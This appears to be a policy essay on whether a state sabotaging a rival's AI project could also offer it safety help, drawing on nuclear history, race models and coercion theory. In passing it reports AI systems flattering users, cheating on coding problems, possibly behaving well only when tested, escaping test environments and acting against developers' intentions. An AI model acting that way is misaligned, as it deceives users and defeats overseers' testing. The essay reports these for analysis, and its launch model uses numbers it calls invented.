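The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that the two companies and their lawyers had discussed a more permanent arrangement earlier that year, a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for weaknesses and dangers. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 relayed the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have had a paying customer's access to the other's commercial models and no access to unreleased ones. Both promised not to keep the other's data.

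These terms were modest, but the deal still failed. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that it reached the contract stage before the companies dropped it, for reasons that have not been made public. Ehsan, who writes for investors and worked from a summary of the reporting, suggests three things that may have worried the lawyers. A tester learns a competitor's weak points. It also collects answers it could use for distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. Finally, if a rival warns a company in writing about a danger, and the company releases the model anyway and someone is hurt, the company will find it much harder to defend itself in court.

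These explanations are reasonable guesses, and two of them apply more strongly between states. American agencies already accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models, so an American offer of joint testing would mean giving those developers the kind of access Washington is trying to restrict. A target that let the coercing state's experts find its weak points would reveal them to a government with a record of sabotage. Legal liability matters less between governments, but a written warning could still do damage, since the coercing state could publish it to justify the next attack.

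Ehsan thinks a rule binding every company would solve the problem, because no company would then lose by going first. But no regulator has the authority to impose such a rule on two rival states.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still trying to cooperate on safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in mid-September that the three had been in talks for several weeks. The same article describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would protect AI companies from antitrust law when they exchange certain kinds of information. The bill covers loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take data. American developers would therefore be sharing warnings partly to defend themselves against China, the country that would have to receive a safety offer. *AI rivals found rare agreement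 on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) explains that even cooperation among American companies faces obstacles, including competition, the pull of profit and opposition from President Trump.

### Incident warnings

In an incident warning, one developer tells another that a system did something dangerous and, ideally, explains why. These warnings are quick to send and use. If one company's AI agent finds a way out of its test environment, another company can check for the same gap that day.

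Both sides first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies don't disclose. A useful arrangement would specify how serious an event must be before anyone has to report it, what the report must contain and who receives it. In a report, the sender admits a failure and may reveal a weakness that it hasn't yet fixed, or that others can exploit in similar systems.

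Sabotage makes the exchange much harder. A target whose training run has failed won't know at first whether the cause was an accident or an attack. If it reports the failure to the coercing state, it may be telling the saboteurs how well their attack worked. A warning from the coercing state could also alarm the target, which would wonder how its rival knew so much about its systems.

A channel can also exist and go unused. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the American defense secretary tried to call his counterpart on the crisis hotline between the two countries, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

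Kimmel asked two small groups to rate twelve topics for official talks on AI safety between the United States and China, both for their value and for the chance of progress. One group consisted of seven former American officials who had taken part in earlier dialogues with China. The other had six people from the AI safety field and from "Track II" talks, in which experts meet without representing their governments. Both groups thought most of the topics valuable, but the former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. Kimmel found the participants mostly through personal contacts, so the poll shows little beyond the opinions of these thirteen informed people. The group that had negotiated with China was the more pessimistic, even though no one had yet attacked a rival's AI project.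 Kimmel recommends that the two governments start by exchanging information about incidents each has seen, which would require little of either.

### Security advice against theft

A state may be less afraid of its rival's AI than of criminals or terrorists getting control of it. After President Trump visited China in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that talks would cover ways to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported.

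Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop common standards for protecting a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The standards would include encryption methods and ways for an outsider to confirm that the protection works without seeing the weights. Countries have cooperated on encryption standards for years while keeping their own systems secret. The main risk of giving a rival detailed advice is that it would reveal gaps in the giver's own defenses.

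A coercing state has another reason to hesitate, because MAIM relies on hacking and better security would keep out its own hackers too. Joint repairs to open-source software, one of the two topics that Kimmel's former officials thought most feasible, would have the same drawback. The coercing state could limit its advice to measures that stop amateurs but not intelligence services, but a competent target would notice the omission and would probably distrust the rest of the offer.

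### Verification tools

Verification tools would let a target prove something about its project, such as how much computing power it used in a training run or whether it trained a model on a particular set of data. A target that could prove it was proceeding carefully could then ask to be spared coercion, though the tools wouldn't make its AI system safer.

Most of these tools are immature. Developers can prove mathematically that a small program meets its specification, but Bucknall and colleagues consider present methods inadequate for language models and complex AI agents. Hardware that records how chips are used is also at an early stage, and would have to resist tampering by the owner. Bucknall and colleagues suggest adding spot checks on chip shipments in case the hardware fails.

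Bucknall and colleagues would reduce the danger of backdoors by developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find faults. That is a good answer for research on the tools, but an inspector who uses them in a data center can also learn what equipment it holds, how it is guarded and where it is vulnerable. Careful rules might contain this risk between ordinary rivals. If the target has already been bombed or hacked, inspections would help the attacker choose its next targets. An attack would therefore turn one of the safer areas in Bucknall and colleagues' ranking into one of the most dangerous for the target, at least once the work moved from research to inspections.

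### Locks for Soviet weapons

One nuclear power has sometimes helped another avoid accidents. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies these cases to explain when states will share technology that prevents accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosions. He argues that a state can share a simple safety device with a rival by explaining the idea, but that a complex one also requires tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people cannot fully write down. Specialists can pass this on only through sustained personal contact, which requires trust because specialists who talk for long enough may give away secrets.

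The simple case is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Around 1960, American officials worried that a thief or a rogue officer might seize one of the weapons they had stationed with allied forces in Europe. President Kennedy ordered the locks for those weapons in June 1962. His officials also wanted the Soviet Union to have something similar, since an unauthorized Soviet launch would kill Americans. That December, a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the American safeguards in a public speech intended partly for the Soviets.

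The Cuban missile crisis had ended only weeks before, so relations were very poor. But the Soviet Union didn't need to trust the United States, because its own engineers could build such locks once they heard that the locks were possible and useful. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on Ding, add that early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Soviet engineers later fitted their own coded locks, but it is hard to establish how much the American hint contributed.

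### Warhead safety with Russia, and the refusal to China

By the 1990s the safety problems were far more complicated. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia had to bring thousands of warheads home from the other former republics, store them securely and take many of them apart, while the state could barely pay its guards. Americans and Russians discussed how warheads behave in fires and crashes, how to transport them and how to respond to an accident. The advice was useful only if it fitted Russian designs that the Russians could not reveal, so people who knew their own weapons well had to talk at length and judge what they could safely say.

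Those people had already met through the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988, when American and Soviet scientists went to each other's test sites to measure nuclear explosions. The directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories exchanged visits in early 1992, and a formal agreement on warhead safety and security, limited to unclassified information, followed at the end of 1994. The scientists had therefore known each other for about six years before their governments approved the most sensitive part of the work, and relations between the two countries were improving for most of that time.

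In the 1990s the United States declined to share warhead safety technology with China. Ding's argument helps explain why. American locks were by then intricate and built deep into the warhead, so explaining them properly would have revealed a good deal about the weapon. American officials also had not built the trust with China that long contact had produced with the Russians. Laboratory exchanges with China on less sensitive subjects began in the mid-1990s but collapsed in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which China denied.

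The refusal did not extend to all nuclear cooperation. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes how the United States and China began to cooperate on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety after their political opening in the early 1970s. China had started late and was eager to learn. In 2016 the two governments opened a joint training center for nuclear security outside Beijing. From 2014 to 2020 experts at Stanford worked with Chinese specialists on dangers such as nuclear terrorism. This work built on long relationships between scientists in the two countries, according to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023).

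Official cooperation has since broken down, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, blames on strategic competition. NTI helped hold an unofficial meeting of experts at the same center in July 2026. The history suggests that personal ties can outlast a political quarrel, though experts may keep talking without sharing much technology. It also shows that rivalry alone was enough to end official cooperation, without an attack on either side's facilities.

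### Aid to Pakistan

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that militants might obtain a Pakistani nuclear weapon. The United States had sanctioned Pakistan over its nuclear program, but it now lifted many of the sanctions and began to help protect the arsenal. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Washington had secretly spent almost $100 million on this over six years. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, equipment to detect nuclear material and training for Pakistani staff.

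Washington stopped short of giving Pakistan its own permissive action links, the coded locks on American nuclear weapons. American officials worried about the law and about revealing their designs. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a secret switch for disabling the weapon, and they did not want Americans to see where they kept the arsenal. Pakistan developed its own coded locks instead. It trusted the most useful American device least, even though the United States was then an ally giving it large amounts of aid.

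### What could still reach a target under attack

The United States wasn't attacking the recipient's nuclear program in any of these cases. The Soviet Union was an enemy, but as far as anyone knows, the United States didn't sabotage its laboratories. Russia was receiving American aid, and Pakistan got help only after Washington had eased its earlier pressure. The United States had also accepted, however unwillingly, that all three would keep their weapons, whereas a coercing state would be offering to make a rival's AI project safer while trying to stop it. The nuclear record therefore can't show that a state can attack a program and teach its staff at the same time.

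Ding's argument suggests that sustained contact would end first. A scientist who has watched colleagues being hacked or killed has good reason to avoid foreigners, who might be collecting names for the next attack. If that scientist meets them anyway, the security services at home may suspect treason. An attack that drives experienced people out of the project also removes those best able to understand the advice. Visits, long joint projects and shared laboratories would not be possible until some time after the attacks stopped, perhaps years.

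Simpler help could still reach the target. A published paper, a testing program whose code anyone can inspect or a short warning about a known fault requires little more of the target than McNaughton's speech required of the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which states work jointly, from coordination, in which each pursues an agreed goal on its own. Coordination is the realistic option for a state under attack. The target could adopt a rule about when to halt a training run without letting its rival's experts into the building.

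It is less clear which kind of technology AI safety resembles. Much AI know-how exists as software, which works the same for whoever runs it, so it is easier to pass on than experience with aging explosives. AI systems can also explain an unfamiliar method and adapt it to a new codebase, so they might replace some of the personal teaching. But much of safety work requires judgment, such as deciding which odd result deserves a week's investigation, or whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested. Nobody seems to have measured how much of that skill a team can learn from documents alone.

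Third parties might provide safety help that the two rivals cannot exchange directly. In 2024, 30 countries, including the United States and China, backed a British-led scientific report on AI safety that gave their researchers a common account of the evidence. An expert from a neutral country could teach a target's staff without working for the government that attacked them, though the target would still want to know who had trained that expert.

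A government that wants to keep the option of closer help would do better to start early. The Russian exchanges grew out of contacts made before the crisis that made them urgent, and the Stanford work in China also relied on older friendships. Unofficial AI talks are already common. Kimmel cites a count of twelve Track II series between China and Western countries, and Siddiqui and colleagues' *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* identifies subjects where the American and Chinese positions already overlap. If one country then sabotaged the other's AI project, the participants in these talks would have the best chance of still getting a reply from the other side.

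## Would safety help make a rushed rebuild safer?

To make an AI system safe, a developer needs the knowledge and the time to apply it. Safety help from a rival supplies knowledge, and ready-made tests can save some time, but they don't extend the deadline that made the target hurry.

In the earlier example, an attack has delayed the target, so with three months of testing it would finish in month seventeen, three months after the coercing state. If the coercing state shares methods that cut the testing to one month, the target finishes in month fifteen. It still loses, so it still has a reason to skip the testing. If the coercing state instead delays its own project by three months, the target can test in full and tie, even without the new methods.

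Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted, makes the same distinction for companies in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. Better safety technology provides more safety for each bit of usefulness a developer gives up, while a larger "safety budget" means the developer gives up more usefulness. One of the paper's cases is a "rushed reasonable developer", who worries about accidents as much as any critic would but has a competitor a year behind and thinks letting that competitor catch up would be disastrous. A target rebuilding under threat could be in this position with much less than a year to spare.

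### A small model of the launch decision

The following model is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers are invented. The target has a working system and must decide how many months, t, to spend on safety before launching it. If it launched at once, the chance of a serious accident would be r0. Safety work lowers that risk at a rate a, so that after t months it is r0·exp(−a·t). Meanwhile the target runs a hazard h each month of losing the project, because an attack destroys it or a rival launches first. The target wants the best chance of launching without an accident, so it maximizes

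exp(−h·t) × (1 − r0·exp(−a·t))

The left-hand factor is the chance that the project survives until launch, and the right-hand factor is the chance that the launch goes well. Call the accident risk at any moment r. A little more safety work gains the target a·r and costs it h·(1 − r), so it stops when the two are equal. That gives the accident risk it accepts:

r = h / (a + h)

If r0 is already below this level, the target launches immediately.

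If r0 is 60 percent, a is 20 percent a month and h is 5 percent a month, the target works on safety for about five and a half months and launches with an accident risk of 20 percent. Each extra month of work would reduce that risk further, but the added exposure to attack or defeat would offset the gain.

The starting risk, r0, does not appear in the formula. It affects how long the target waits but not the risk it finally accepts, which matters a good deal for what a rival can achieve by helping.

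| Change | Months before launch | Accident risk at launch | Chance of reaching launch | Chance that the project causes an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 20% | 76% | 15% |
| Shared methods double a | 4.2 | 11% | 81% | 9% |
| Restraint halves h | 8.4 | 11% | 81% | 9% |
| Shared methods double a, attacks double h | 2.7 | 20% | 76% | 15% |
| A one-time gift halves r0 to 30% | 2.0 | 20% | 90% | 18% |

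Making all safety work twice as fast helps exactly as much here as halving the hazard through restraint. But if a coercing state shares methods that do this and also doubles the hazard, the target stays at 20 percent, as if the state had done neither.

The one-time gift could be a repair for a known fault, which removes half the danger on the first day but doesn't speed up work on the rest. The target then launches after two months instead of five and a half, with the same accident risk at launch as before. This is an example of risk compensation, because the target has used the safety improvement to launch earlier than it would otherwise have risked. The project also spends less time exposed to attack, so it is more likely to reach launch, and the overall chance that it causes an accident rises from 15 to 18 percent. In this example, a coercing state that feared accidents most would have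 done better to withhold the repair.

A large enough gift of finished safety tools does reduce the accident risk. If it cut r0 from 60 to 10 percent, the target would launch at once with a 10 percent risk, because it would have no waiting time left to give up. A gift also helps if the target is so frightened that it would have launched immediately anyway. At a hazard of 40 percent a month, the target does no safety work and launches with a 60 percent risk. Halving r0 lowers that risk to 30 percent. Doubling the speed of safety work lowers it only to 50 percent, because even then the target would spend just two weeks on that work. Finished tools therefore help a desperate target more, while a target with a few months for safety work gains more from faster methods.

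### Help that reveals danger

In the model, the target knows its own accident risk, but no developer of advanced AI can estimate that risk with any precision. Suppose the target believes that r0 is 30 percent when it is really 60. It launches after two months, thinking the risk has fallen to 20 percent when it is really 40. If a test or an incident warning corrected the mistake, the target would wait five and a half months and launch at a true risk of 20 percent, even though nobody had given it any more time.

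For this reason, evaluations and warnings may do more good than their modest content suggests. The target is tempted to launch sooner when it receives a method that removes danger, but has a reason to wait when it learns that it had underestimated a danger. Redwood Research likewise considers evidence of risk a main way to increase the safety budget of a developer who shares one's values but underestimates the danger. The delay depends on the target believing its attacker's warning. If the target had overestimated the danger, accurate information would give it a reason to launch sooner.

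### Letting the target earn a lower hazard

So far the hazard has not depended on what the target does, but it would if the threat largely spared inspected projects. Suppose the hazard is 2.5 percent a month for an inspected project and 10 percent for any other, and a and r0 keep their initial values.

An inspected target launches after 8.4 months with an accident risk of 11 percent. It has a 0.72 chance of launching successfully, so it can expect about 0.72 of the prize. A target that refuses inspection launches after about three months with an accident risk of 33 percent, and can expect only 0.50. If the target believes the condition, it therefore gains 0.22 of the prize by accepting. Safety knowledge helps most when the target also has time to use it, and sharing methods that double a would reduce the inspected project's accident risk further, to about 6 percent.

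If the target refuses inspection, the threat raises its accident risk to 33 percent, from the 20 percent it would have accepted under the flat hazard of 5 percent. With these numbers, the conditional threat lowers the expected accident risk only if the target is more than 60 percent likely to agree to inspection.

In the model, the inspected target chooses to spend its extra months on safety because waiting has become less dangerous. But Redwood Research warns that a developer pressured from outside works to satisfy whoever is applying the pressure, which can differ a lot from reducing risk. An inspected target might put its best people on passing the inspection.

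A required testing period would be a more direct way to stop the target from using safety help to move faster. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, annawang (2026) proposed one for AI companies. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using that version internally for anything except safety tests. The wait would be ten days at first and possibly up to ninety later.

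If the target in the model had to keep to its original five and a half months, the gift that halves r0 would reduce the accident risk at launch from 20 to 10 percent. The target would still gain from accepting these terms, since its chance of a successful launch would rise from 61 to 68 percent. But it could raise that chance to 72 percent by taking the gift and launching early. The coercing state would therefore need some way to check that the target kept to the schedule, and annawang's proposal relies on a legislature and an auditor that two rival states don't share.

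### What the model leaves out

The target in the model treats an accident as no worse than losing the prize. If an accident also caused the target damage equal to the value of the prize, it would accept a risk of 10 percent instead of 20. A small gift of safety help would still only speed up the rebuild. The target ignores harm to other countries, which is the coercing state's reason for offering help.

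The model also assumes fixed hazards, but real ones would change. A rival may be more likely to attack as the launch approaches, which would shorten the wait. It may also speed up its own project when it sees the target hurrying. The model has a single decision-maker, whereas in a real state a minister who fears losing the race may overrule engineers who fear an accident.

It is convenient to assume that each month removes the same share of the remaining risk, and others have used something similar. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player race to AGI with an exponential term that also depends on waiting time and whose rate increases with spending on safety research. But the returns to that spending diminish, so the second doubling of a would cost more than the first. Faster methods may not help at all with some dangers. annawang notes that more capable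 models have problems that are harder to find in short tests, including those involving long tasks, memory or large groups of AI agents working together. To find a fault that appears only after an agent has been running for weeks, the target has to run the agent that long.

### Shared safety knowledge in published race models

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three co-authors have studied risk compensation in a model where developers give up safety to gain performance rather than to save time. Modeling Cooperation, which turned the model into an interactive tool, explains it in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. Each company chooses how capable to make its system, and more capable systems are riskier. A shared safety breakthrough would let every company keep its present performance at lower risk. But each company also wants to outdo its competitors, so it may build a more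 capable system instead, and competition can cancel the entire safety benefit.

The exception is a company at its "performance boundary", where further performance would be too expensive. Such a company can't convert the breakthrough into performance, so the risk falls. Small safety improvements may achieve nothing until they bring companies to this boundary. The boundary has the same effect as immediate launch in the timing model, where a target that can't go any faster keeps the full benefit of a safety gift.

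Modeling Cooperation thinks a safety improvement is highly unlikely to increase total risk in practice, because that result requires restrictive assumptions. The rise from 15 to 18 percent in the timing model instead happens because a quicker project is more likely to survive until launch. A coercing state should take that possibility more seriously than a company would, since its own attacks are among the things that might have stopped the project.

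*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds hostility to the calculation. In its model, two states race to use a dangerous technology, and in each period a state can wait and learn more or use some version of what it has. The most powerful version offers the best chance of winning but also the greatest chance of a disaster that hurts both states. "Enmity" measures how bad losing the race is, on a scale where a shared disaster counts as 1.

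In their example with enmity at 0.3, a state that is behind can reasonably hold back as long as its most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 17 percent per attempt. Below that level, both states always use the most powerful version they have. A safety improvement that lowered the risk from just above 17 percent to just below it would therefore make the race as a whole more dangerous.

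When enmity is high, a state may already be using its riskiest technology, and in that case making the technology safer reduces the danger to everyone. Safety help may therefore be most effective when relations are worst, which is encouraging for an offer made after an attack, since few things raise enmity more. But Stafford and colleagues also find that higher enmity never lowers the risk of disaster and often raises it, so a coercing state couldn't make the world safer by attacking first so that its advice would do more good.

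They suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back safety results until the work can reduce the risk substantially, and should concentrate on a less powerful version of the technology so that states choose it over the riskier one. Modeling Cooperation's tool supports the related idea that safety methods reduce risk if they stop working as performance increases, because a developer who pushes performance further loses the benefit. These points favor offering a target a fairly complete set of methods for a modest system over a steady supply of small improvements to its most ambitious one.

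Faster safety research does not necessarily end a race either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace. Even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by slowing down alone. The paper also describes a more cautious pattern, in which the leading firm stops at a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe and waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up.

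A leader can gain time by sharing knowledge in exchange for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it, much as countries that renounced nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. Their model doesn't include spending on safety, but they note that such a bargain would ease the pressure to skimp on it, since one side would no longer be competing. The shared knowledge is an incentive to accept the bargain, so it needn't concern safety. The bargain also requires the target to stop the dangerous work, whereas a target that is offered safety methods might continue rebuilding.

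### Do developers test less when they are in a hurry?

All these models assume that competition makes developers trade some safety for speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume this too, citing earlier work on AI races. The best available evidence on actual behavior comes from companies under commercial pressure, none of which was rebuilding after an attack.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which draws on the same report, compares six months of testing for GPT-4 in 2023 with later periods sometimes shorter than a week. One tester called the change reckless and thought this was the time for more caution.

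A shorter test isn't necessarily worse. In the timing model, doubling the speed of safety work cuts the wait from 5.5 to 4.2 months and nearly halves the accident risk. Evidence that hurry has made a system less safe would have to come from the faults that remain when it is released.

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, finds that the leading companies' own reports typically describe external testing that lasted between a few days and a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies sometimes held a finished model for many months before releasing it. He accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing a larger share of the known or easily discoverable problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model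 that flattered users excessively, and users reported that widely available coding systems, including Anthropic's, cheated on programming problems. A few failures can't establish how much of the change was due to competition, but they are evidence against the idea that testing had simply become more efficient.

Brundage also notes that, as of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their written policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. These companies already knew how to apply the safeguards, and more knowledge wouldn't remove the competitive reason for relaxing them.

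Learning about a fault also doesn't guarantee that a developer will fix it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 outside evaluations of leading AI models published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86 percent, they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company, such as a change to the model or a new restriction on access. Companies may have made some repairs without announcing them or crediting the evaluator, so the true rate of inaction is probably lower. But these evaluators had no record of sabotaging the companies, and a developer would have more reason to ignore warnings from a rival that had attacked its project.

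More recent events show that developers in a fierce race can also slow down. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' intentions, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that they had slowed some of their training to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). The training was reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. That month, Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which would mean slowing the development of more capable AI so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

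These slowdowns fit the idea that evidence of danger can lengthen safety work even while competition continues. It is harder to establish whether the extra time made the models safer. Cotra writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that a good score on a company's tests may mean only that training taught the model to pass them. The two companies also may have had more freedom to wait than a target would, since neither expected a foreign government to destroy its data centers in the meantime.

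## Why would a state under attack disbelieve the offer?

A guard who shouts "stop or I'll shoot" is also promising not to shoot if the intruder stops. An intruder who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that coercion works through the expectation of further violence, not the damage already done. The victim therefore has to understand which behavior will bring more violence and which will prevent it.

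The promise is harder to believe once an attack has begun. A guard who has not fired can show restraint by continuing to hold fire. But an army that orders its enemy to retreat a mile must convince him that it won't then shoot him or demand a second mile. Schelling thought this was difficult without a long record of keeping such promises. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, quotes the passage in support of its own theory.

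When a state sabotages a rival's AI project and then offers safety help, the rival may want the help and still reject the terms, because it doubts that slowing down or admitting inspectors would end the sabotage.

### The assurance dilemma

Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, traces much of the failure of coercion to this doubt. A coercing state must make its threat believable, so it builds up its forces, recruits allies, wins over its own legislature or begins to inflict some damage. Each of these steps also makes it easier for someone to punish the target after it complies, or harder for the coercing state to hold back. A target that notices this may believe the threat and still refuse, because it expects to suffer whatever it does. If the coercing state then concludes that its threat was too weak, it will add pressure, which makes its promise of restraint even less believable.

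An inducement is no substitute for that promise. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States secretly offered to withdraw its missiles from Turkey, which was an inducement, and pledged not to invade Cuba, which was an assurance. Pauly's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, argues that the pledge mattered more, citing research in Soviet archives that found the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was preparing to accept American terms without the missile trade. Pauly acknowledges that this is a minority view. If it is right, even the most generous package of safety research would influence a target less than a believable promise to stop attacking.

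Strong states have a poor record of compelling weaker ones. Pauly cites a count in which they achieved their aims only 36 percent of the time, and estimates of 18 to 31 percent for American threats. These figures fit his theory but don't establish it. The political scientist Todd Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, lists many other explanations, including that powerful states demand too much or underestimate their opponents' determination. American governments do seem to neglect assurance, though. Pauly counted the threats and assurances in the National Security Strategy documents published since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats.

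### Punishment after compliance

Attacking another state is expensive and sometimes deadly, so many scholars have assumed that a coercing state would stop once it got what it wanted. Pauly gives several reasons why it might not.

The attacker may never have meant to stop. It can use talks to gain time to prepare and to make the other side look responsible for the war. Japan kept its diplomats negotiating with Washington in 1941 after it had decided to fight. An attacker may also want to weaken its rival further or make an example of it. After Cambodia seized an American ship in 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger called for air strikes even after he had secured the crew's release, to discourage others from taking hostages. The temptation to keep attacking is greater in an AI race, because a rival that has just agreed to slow down is also easier to overtake.

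Sometimes the coercing state backs several demands with the same punishment. Pauly calls such demands entangled. If a state is sabotaging its rival's data centers over both AI and a territorial dispute, the rival can concede on AI and still be sabotaged over the territory.

A coercing state can also lose control of its partners. At Fort William Henry in 1757, a French general agreed to terms of surrender with a British garrison and prepared to let it leave. France's Native allies had come to fight for plunder alone, and felt cheated when the terms denied it to them. Some of them attacked the retreating column and killed or wounded dozens of people. Legislatures can cause a similar problem. In 2017 the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift some of the sanctions on Russia, so a president who promised to lift them might have been unable to.

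Finally, the coercing state may change its mind because of what it learns when the target complies. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes a "cheater's dilemma", in which a state that confesses to past violations only strengthens the suspicion that it is hiding more. Safety help could create the same problem for an AI developer. Foreign experts who test the developer's model will learn how capable it is. If it is more advanced than the coercing state believed, that state may decide it asked for too little.

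### South Africa, Iraq and Libya

Pauly tested these ideas on four nuclear programs, including South Africa's. In the 1970s and 1980s, foreign governments pressed South Africa both to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and to end apartheid. Pauly concluded from internal documents that South African leaders expected sanctions to continue if they gave way only on nuclear weapons. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues until Congress passed broad sanctions against apartheid. South Africa secretly built nuclear weapons. It later dismantled them, but Pauly thinks the white government's refusal to leave them to a Black-majority successor is enough to explain that decision.

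After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq complied for a time. It destroyed its banned weapons programs and admitted inspectors, but it disclosed only what it thought its enemies already knew. Pauly uses recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings to trace how his circle came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose defiance. Cebul and colleagues cite a similar complaint from his minister Tariq Aziz, who said that Iraq had no guarantee against attack whether it complied or not. The case is an imperfect test of the theory because Washington also refused to promise that Saddam could stay in power, and a ruler may resist a demand for his removal even if he trusts every promise that comes with it.

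Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003, and many people credit the invasion of Iraq earlier that year. Pauly agrees that the invasion made Muammar Qaddafi more willing to explore a deal, but finds that it also deepened Qaddafi's fear that the United States and Britain would disarm him and attack anyway. By Pauly's account, the two governments needed months to reassure him. Eight years later, American and British air power helped rebels overthrow him. Every later target can see what happened to a ruler who complied, although Iran still signed a nuclear agreement in 2015.

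Coercion over weapons programs often wins some concessions. Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop nuclear programs with threats of sanctions or force, 15 of which produced concessions. He defines concessions generously, including temporary and partial steps such as closing one facility, and he doesn't treat the success rate as evidence for or against the assurance dilemma. But the count suggests that a target can deeply distrust its attacker and still yield on some points.

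### Strength and a record of restraint

Cebul and colleagues argue that power makes a state's threats more believable and its promises less so. A stronger state is more willing to carry out a threat because it can expect to win, and for the same reason it is more likely to make another demand later. It can offset this with a reputation for restraint, earned by leaving earlier targets alone after they complied. Pauly adds that rivals of similar strength should find it easier to reassure each other, since each can punish the other for breaking a bargain.

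Cebul and colleagues tested their theory in March 2018 with a survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers, and threatened to challenge American forces nearby if Washington refused. The survey randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over a different group of islands or had since pressed Vietnam for more.

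Respondents then rated how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused the demand, and even if it accepted. They also recommended how firmly the United States should resist.

When China was the stronger side, respondents' belief in its threat rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and their belief in its restraint fell by about 0.2. When China had kept its agreement with Vietnam, belief in its restraint rose by about a third of a point, but belief in its threat did not clearly change. This record also made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

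But greater Chinese power also made them less willing to resist, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the promise. Cebul and colleagues don't think this will always happen. Their typical respondent thought China was about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat more convincing. They suggest that if a target is already sure the threat will be carried out, extra power may mainly make the promise less believable.

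A state whose data centers are under attack is close to that position, though the survey can't show how it would react, because nobody in the story had attacked the United States. Most respondents were also ordinary citizens, not officials, although a subgroup that more closely resembled policymakers gave similar answers. Respondents trusted China more when it had left Vietnam alone for five years, and a state in the middle of a sabotage campaign can't show comparable restraint.

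### The second demand

Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* uses a simple model to show that ordinary bargaining can also produce the fear of a second demand. The coercing state demands a share of something worth 1. If the target refuses, the two sides fight for all of it, and each suffers losses from the fighting. The coercing state doesn't know whether the target is "tough", meaning these losses would be low, or "weak", meaning they would be high.

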